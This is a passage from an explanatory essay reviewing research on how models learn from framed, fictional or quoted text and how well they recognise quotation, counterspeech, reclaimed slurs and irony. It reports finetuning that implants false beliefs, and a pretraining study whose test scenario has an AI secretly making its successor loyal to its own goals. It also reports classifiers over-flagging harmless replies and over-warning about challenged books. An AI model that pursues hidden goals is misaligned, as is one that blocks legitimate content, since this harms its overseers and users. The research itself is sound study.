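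The best general explanation is probably that pretraining mixes all kinds of text together. A model that treated Hogwarts as an ordinary British school would make worse predictions about real schools and about reviews of the books, and training would correct it. Finetuning on a single claim provides hardly any text that would correct the model in this way. Even the web pages that Slocum and colleagues mixed in would rarely have mentioned baking temperatures. The Vesuvius experiment supports this explanation, because the model rejected the claim while training included the 150 questions that countered it, and accepted the claim soon after they were removed.

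Some critics suspect that the finetuning method influenced the results. Both teams used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones fixed. Negation Neglect reports stable results when the number of added parameters varied, but its tools didn't allow training the whole model. Critics also wanted to see training that made smaller changes to the parameters at each step and covered many different claims at once.

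Sutradhar and Roger provide some evidence on this question. They trained a model on documents about roughly a thousand facts, most of them false. They put a tag stating the fact before each document but didn't train the model to predict the tag. They also included ordinary requests, with answers from the original model, to keep the trained model's behavior the same when there was no tag. In trial runs with small training steps, the model accepted a false fact when the tag was present, but without the tag it accepted the fact no more than the original model did. With steps two or four times as large, it believed the facts without the tag as well.

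The model trained with tags also kept more of its ability to tell fiction from fact. Its separation score was 0.985 for famous fiction and 0.842 for made-up names, much better than the models trained on a single fact. So a model can learn to keep content within a frame, at least when training is gentle and includes examples of what to do outside the frame. Pretraining on a varied corpus roughly meets both conditions, which is a reason to expect pretrained models to handle fiction better than the Negation Neglect results imply.

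A model may still fail to recognize an obscure, realistic novel as fiction. One commenter proposed looking for a novel that models had memorized but hardly anyone had discussed, and asking the models about its events. The researchers had considered such natural experiments and found them hard to interpret.

One rough test used retracted scientific papers, which usually carry a notice at the top. In some cases, models answered a relevant question with a paper's discredited findings but reported the retraction when asked about the paper itself. This looks like Negation Neglect in ordinary training data. But the corpus may also have contained copies of the paper from before the retraction, and the models could have learned the findings from those copies, which had no notice.

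Another objection is that people have the same weakness. They find a statement more believable if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The researchers replied that, as far as they could tell from the psychological literature, attaching a denial to the statement cancels the effect in people, though they were unsure whether this holds in the long term.

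### Stories about misbehaving AI

The experiments on labels all used finetuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) instead tested whether models learn to misbehave when pretrained on text about misbehaving AI systems. Such text ranges from safety research to science fiction, and some of the study's material was fiction.

They compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters. One trained on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with hostile descriptions of intelligent machines such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The last two trained on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other. These documents included news articles, research papers, passages of science fiction and film plots.

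Each test question described a situation and offered two actions. In one question, an AI system designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the system's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any post-training.

| Training text | Questions matched to the artificial documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
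| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The added documents about bad behavior had a small effect that didn't carry over to other questions. Filtering had a larger effect, but it removed over 9% of the pretraining text, including most factual discussion of AI, so the effect can't be attributed to stories about HAL alone. Documents about good behavior had by far the largest effect. Many of them described an AI system that considers a harmful action and decides against it, so a model can apparently train on descriptions of bad behavior without learning it if the documents show the system rejecting it.

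The differences partly survived post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 34% of the time, and the model with added good examples did so 9% of the time. After post-training, the model with added bad examples did better than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues connect this with the 4chan experiment, in which toxic pretraining text made later treatment more effective.

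Each model was trained only once, and choosing between two written actions is a simple test. More importantly for fiction, the study didn't compare different forms of document. A film plot about a treacherous computer may have influenced the models less than a news report of the same events, or just as much.

The results also don't prove that the models misread the stories. The questions were about what an AI assistant would do, and stories about AI are evidence of how writers expect AI to behave, whether or not the writers approve. A novel full of brutal sea captains might teach a model that sea captains are brutal, but that would matter mainly when the model wrote about sea captains. Stories about AI differ because chatbots are AI systems and developers train them to describe themselves that way. Most insults in fiction come from characters less closely linked to the assistant.

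### From false claims to insults

Tom's outburst about bakers claims that they are lazy and also expresses contempt for them. The experiments on belief apply most directly to the claim. If models neglect frames in pretraining as they do in finetuning, a model might learn a stereotype from novels written to attack it.

Quotation could be especially weak protection. "Ed Sheeran did not win" worked because the false statement never appeared on its own. In "'Bakers are lazy fools,' said Tom", the complete insult appears before the words that attribute it to Tom, much as in the documents whose denials failed. Reporting only that Tom had been rude about bakers would avoid the problem, but few people would want to read a novel with all its dialogue written that way. None of these studies tested quotation directly, and models may handle it better because it is much more familiar to them than a document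 with a warning wrapped around it.

Whether a model picks up the contempt is a question about its behavior, so the closest evidence is the experiment that put warnings before bad conversations. The result is worrying, but those conversations showed an AI assistant misbehaving, and the researchers tested the model as an AI assistant. A model trained on a quarrel between two characters should be less likely to imitate either of them.

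The argument from repetition also works differently for insults. A novel rarely repeats one false claim thousands of times, but a pretraining corpus contains millions of sentences in which people abuse each other. If a general habit of insulting people can spread from fiction to a model's other writing, the corpus contains more than enough examples to cause this. But it also contains far more text without insults, which should counteract the habit, as reviews and encyclopedias counteract the belief that Hogwarts is real.

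Control tokens and written labels reduced toxic output in several experiments. This doesn't contradict the results on false claims, because the developers used the labels again when the model generated text. In NVIDIA's experiment, most of the benefit disappeared without the labels at that stage.

The tests of false claims were closer to that unlabeled condition, because the models had trained on documents marked as false or fictional and were then asked ordinary questions without any such mark. A content warning before an old racist newspaper article would probably work the same way. It might teach a model what kind of text follows a warning, but users don't include a warning when they ask ordinary questions.

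## Can trained models recognise fiction, quotation and endorsement when they read?

The denials in the Negation Neglect experiments had little effect during finetuning but worked fairly well when a model read them in its prompt. A model also reads text in its prompt when a moderator asks it whether a post is abusive, or when a novelist asks it to continue a scene. The prompt contains the whole passage, including "said Tom", and the model's parameters don't change as it reads.

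Models have become much better at recognizing quotation, and they can usually tell who is speaking in a novel. They do worse when the evidence is missing from the text, as it often is with reclaimed slurs. Few researchers have tested whether models can tell which views a novel endorses.

### What the previous comment adds

In 2020 it was unclear how much context affected even people's judgements of toxicity. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues showed two groups of crowd workers 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages (*Toxicity Detection*, 2020). One group saw each comment alone, and the other also saw the discussion's title and the previous comment. The groups disagreed on 13 comments, of which nine seemed toxic only with context and four only without it. One of the four was a question about how people might misread a flame on a gay pride emblem.

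The two groups disagreed on only 13 comments, or 5% of the total, but neither group labeled many comments as toxic. The group without context labeled 11 as toxic and the group with context labeled 16, and only seven comments were on both lists. Some of this disagreement may have nothing to do with context, since the groups had different members and only three people from each group rated any one comment.

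Pavlopoulos and colleagues then collected labels for another 20,000 comments, half of them rated in context, and used them to train several classifiers. They found no evidence that giving a classifier the previous comment made it more accurate. Only 151 of the 10,000 comments rated in context were toxic, so the classifiers had few examples for learning how context changes a comment's rating. The classifiers were also far simpler than current language models, and the result is now mainly of historical interest.

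### Replies that quote hate speech

Counterspeech, which answers hateful or false posts, is a harder test because it often repeats the words it opposes. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) collected pairs of texts, such as a claim that Jews are born greedy and a reply that traces this claim to medieval stereotypes. They asked models whether each text used hateful language or only mentioned it. GPT-4, one of the best models then available, misclassified 20% of the replies as using hateful language.

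They also asked the models, along with some older classifiers, whether each text was hate speech:

| Classifier | Replies called hate speech | Hate speech missed |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen HateBERT | 24.4% | 77.8% |
| Perspective, toxicity | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |

GPT-4 wrongly flagged replies more often when it had mistaken a mention for a use. Across the hate speech test and a similar one on misinformation, it wrongly flagged 16% of the replies it had mistaken for uses, compared with 5% of those it had correctly identified as mentions.

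GPT-4 labeled replies as hate speech more often when they contained quotation marks, even though quotation marks ought to make a mention easier to recognize. It did so for two of the seven replies with quotation marks (29%) and six of the 83 without them (7%), which is weak evidence by itself. The misinformation test showed the same pattern with somewhat more examples. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people tend to quote word for word when the language is especially severe. If so, the severity of the language, rather than the quotation marks, may cause the errors.

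Most of GPT-4's false alarms disappeared when the prompt explained the difference between using hateful language and mentioning it. The new prompt defined use and mention, stated that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful, gave examples and told the model to reason step by step. The share of replies wrongly labelled hate speech fell from 8.89% to 1.55%, while the share of real hate speech that GPT-4 detected fell only from 80.0% to 77.6%. The explanation alone and the examples alone each reduced false alarms to about 5%. The 8.89% figure has a margin of error of five percentage points, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

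Later tests mostly use HateCheck, a 2021 collection of 3,728 short English texts, 173 of which quote hate speech to challenge it. Older open-weight models misclassified most texts of this kind. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), Llama 3 got 94% wrong, Flan-T5 85% and Mistral 77%, averaged over several definitions of hate speech.

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran HateCheck in September 2026 on four recent models from Chinese companies. Each scored between 95% and 97% overall, with hateful and harmless texts weighted equally. On the texts that quote hate speech, Wang and Song single out MiniMax M3.1 Flash, which misjudged 27 of 173, or 16%. That is still a lot of wrongly flagged replies, but far fewer than Llama 3 flagged.

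MiniMax's explanations for these mistakes mentioned that the words were quoted but still treated them as objectionable, in one case "even though it is presented as a quotation". If the explanations are accurate, the model recognised the quotation but applied a rule against repeating such language. Clearer instructions might correct this. But models' stated reasons don't always match what produced their answers.

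A model with a high average can also be inconsistent in classifying plain abuse. Hy4 Preview, another of the four, classified "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hate speech but the same sentence about women as personal dislike. It missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than otherwise identical statements about other groups. A definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic didn't significantly narrow the gap.

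Counterspeech is a weak point in other languages too. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai, Vietnamese and four languages spoken in Singapore. OpenAI's o3, since superseded, did best in every language, with F1 scores between 80 and 89 out of 100. Without extra training, models generally did worst on texts that quote or refer to hate speech to condemn it.

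### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a group targeted by a slur sometimes reclaim it and use it among themselves with affection or pride. A reader usually needs to know who is talking to whom to recognize this, and a short post may not include that information.

Even people from the group a word targets often disagree about how to label posts containing it. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 300 posts containing the n-word, the b-word or a slur against gay men, and asked members of the communities concerned to label them. Agreement was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the slur against gay men and 0.21 for the b-word, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study had only 21 annotators, recruited through networks of AI researchers, so they can't represent whole communities.

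Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, compared the majority view of these annotators with classifications by GPT-4o, three small open-weight models and four moderation systems. On a similar scale, agreement ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Nearly every score for the n-word was negative, which is worse than chance. The annotators considered about 59% of the posts reclaimed, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service did better, and only when the prompt included definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use.

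The definitions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. Words from the definition of reclaimed use appeared even in explanations of why a post was derogatory. ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, became more accurate after Chance and Chang added a line permitting reclaimed language, but largely because it also became more lenient toward derogatory posts.

Explaining the difference between use and mention had helped GPT-4 much more, probably because a reply to hate speech contains the evidence a model needs, such as the phrase "the charge that", and the explanation helps the model interpret it. A definition cannot provide missing information about who wrote a post.

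The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the annotators labeled each post on the assumption that its author belonged to the group, while two of the moderation systems classified text only by whether it was harmful. The models were also old by late 2026. There is little evidence on newer models, but in Wang and Song's test, GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 13 harmless statements about Black people, eight of which contained reclaimed slurs.

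### Irony, speakers and narrators

Ironic writers use words without endorsing them, often without a marker as clear as quotation marks. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, had 59 models sort 1,000 posts about academic research into five categories, including sarcasm. The best inexpensive models gave the expected label 97% to 99% of the time. Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on a personal computer, did so for only 4% of the hardest sarcastic posts.

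GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote those posts, however, and Haman assigned a label only when three leading models agreed on it, so the test leaves out ambiguous cases. Accuracy on real tweets is much lower. *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, with a basic prompt, a GPT model reached 74% accuracy and a Gemini model 54%. The Gemini model labelled almost every tweet ironic, including 94% of those that weren't. Adding examples to the prompt raised its accuracy to 61%. Some tweets may be impossible to judge outside their original conversation, so even an excellent reader would probably score below Haman's figures on real tweets.

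Novels usually give a reader more help. To interpret an insult in a novel, a model first has to work out who is speaking. *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (Michel, Attali and Epure, 2026) tested this on more than 35,000 quotations from 22 classic English novels. The table shows the share of quotations that the paper's specialized system and Llama 3 8B, a small language model from 2024, matched to the right character.

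| How the narrator introduces the speaker | Specialized system | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as in "said Tom" | 99.3% | 94.9% |
| By a pronoun or description, as in "he said" | 95.5% | 93.1% |
| Not at all | 89.3% | 81.8% |
| All quotations | 94.5% | 89.8% |

Both systems had a list of characters to choose from, which made the task easier. But much larger models are now available and may well do better than Llama 3 8B. Michel and colleagues also examined their system's pretrained model before finetuning it. The model already contained information connecting distant mentions of the same character, so pretraining had taught it part of what a reader needs to attribute Carlos's insults to Carlos.

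A model could attribute every line to the right speaker and still not recognise whether the novel endorses what the speaker says. *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* (2025) comes closest to testing this. It tested six models on first-person accounts whose narrators may mislead the reader, as the narrator of *Pale Fire* does, and describes the task as very difficult. Models have improved since then, and the experiment used only short extracts, so a current model given the whole book might do better.

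### Restricted books

In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, Yu, Knox and Wang (2026) asked six models about 400 books. Half, including *Beloved* and *1984*, were "restricted", meaning that someone had formally asked a US school or library to remove them or limit access to them. The rest were classics and bestsellers of similar periods and genres, such as *Jane Eyre* and *Life of Pi*, that didn't appear on the American Library Association's lists of challenged books.

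The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-Plus and Grok-4.1-Fast. Each model answered 17 questions about each book, for a total of 40,800 replies. Some questions asked for a summary or the main themes. In others, the user was a teacher planning a lesson or a parent wondering whether a 14-year-old should read the book.

The models refused to answer only 30 times. They were more likely to warn about restricted books, with phrases such as "mature content" in 44.6% of replies, against 33.3% for the others. Yu and colleagues also used keywords to count how often replies named particular kinds of content:

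| Content | Replies on restricted books | Replies on other books |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 87.5% | 44.5% |
| LGBTQ+ themes | 24.6% | 1.0% |
| Race or racism | 30.4% | 14.0% |
| Drugs or alcohol | 19.3% | 13.8% |
| Religion | 17.6% | 16.2% |
| Strong language | 49.1% | 54.9% |
| Violence | 76.0% | 86.0% |

They used complaint records and a check of a fifth of the books to estimate that 60% to 70% of the restricted books really contain sexual content, compared with about 5% of the others. They conclude that the models exaggerate a real difference between the two groups.

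Their figures don't quite support this. The share of replies naming sexual content differs by 43 percentage points between the two groups, but by their own estimates the share of books containing it differs by about 60. The models named sexual content too often for both groups, and the excess was larger for the unrestricted books. The counting method may explain some of this excess, since a reply telling a parent that a novel has no sexual content would still count as naming it.

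There is better evidence that a book's presence on the list affects the answers. Suppose that 70% of the restricted books contain sexual content. Every book received the same number of questions, so those books account for 70% of the replies about restricted books. Since 87.5% of the replies mentioned sexual content, at least 17.5 percentage points must come from the other books. This means that at least 58% of the replies about restricted books without sexual content mentioned it. For unrestricted books without sexual content, the same reasoning gives at most 47%. Two of the questions asked why people objected to a book, which may explain part of this difference.

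The result for violence was the opposite, which Yu and colleagues find especially informative. They argue that models treat the violence in classics such as *War and Peace* and *A Tale of Two Cities* as historically instructive, and therefore that purpose and framing affect how models interpret a text.

The experiment can't establish this, because the prompts gave the models only a title and an author's name, with no passage whose framing they could interpret. A model can also name the violence in *A Tale of Two Cities* without accepting it as instructive, and the keyword counts don't separate approval from criticism. A simpler explanation is that many classics are violent, while Americans who want a book removed from a library rarely give violence as the main reason.

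The models may just be repeating what people write about the books. Yu and colleagues note that training text includes news stories and library reports that link particular titles with complaints. A model could learn from these that a novel is controversial without learning how the author presents the controversial scenes. The high rate of sexual mentions for restricted books that contain no sexual content fits this explanation well.

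The models clearly responded to the user's purpose in asking. When the user wanted a library catalog note on why a book had been challenged, warnings were 19 percentage points more common for restricted books than for the others. The gap was 13.5 points when a parent asked about a 14-year-old, and there was no gap when the user asked for the most explicit scenes. Testing whether models also respond to the author's purpose would require showing them the text. One could write an admiring and a critical version of the same violent scene and see whether a model tells them apart without a title.

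### When users ask for fiction

Models can also make the opposite mistake of accepting a claim of fiction too readily. Calling something a story doesn't change what a reader could do with it, and a user may want the content for a purpose outside the story. A model therefore has to consider what the text could be used for as well as how a character means it. Developers can't stop a model misreading novels simply by making it more permissive whenever a prompt mentions one.

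Treating all dark fiction as suspect would also be a bad solution, because people often ask for fiction. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) studied 573,453 English conversations with ChatGPT models, held through a free website in 2023 and 2024. About 34% included a request for fiction, defined broadly to include roleplay and erotica. A few heavy users inflate that figure: 2% of the users who asked for fiction produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. The share drops to 7.1% when only one conversation per user is counted. The site didn't require an account and probably attracted unusual users, so neither figure should be applied to chatbots in general.

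Automatic classifiers flagged 35% of the fiction conversations as toxic. The totals imply that they flagged about 7% of the other conversations, and that fiction made up about 71% of all flagged conversations. More than a quarter of the fiction was sexually explicit, which probably explains many of the flags. Still, a safety classifier would have many opportunities to mistake a villain's threats for a user's.

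### What good reading shows about training

When a model correctly handles a quotation, it must have learned something in training about what phrases like "he said" and "the charge that" mean. Michel and colleagues' results suggest that models learn some of this during pretraining. But chatbots also go through post-training, which may include examples of harmful and harmless requests, so we can't credit all of their success to the pretraining corpus.

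A model's ability to interpret a passage correctly also does not show how training on that passage affected it. Slocum and colleagues' models recognized a disclaimer but often learned the false claims anyway.

A model's misreading of a passage is also uncertain evidence about the effects of its training. GPT-4's false alarms fell by more than four fifths when Gligorić and colleagues explained the distinction between use and mention in the prompt, although its parameters had not changed. The model could already largely make the distinction, but the original instructions hadn't led it to do so. A model that labels Tom's outburst abusive may likewise have identified Tom as a character and applied a strict rule anyway. Another model might attribute the outburst correctly but still have learned a bias against bakers from novels like this one. To detect that bias, researchers would need to ask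 the model about bakers without showing it the novel.
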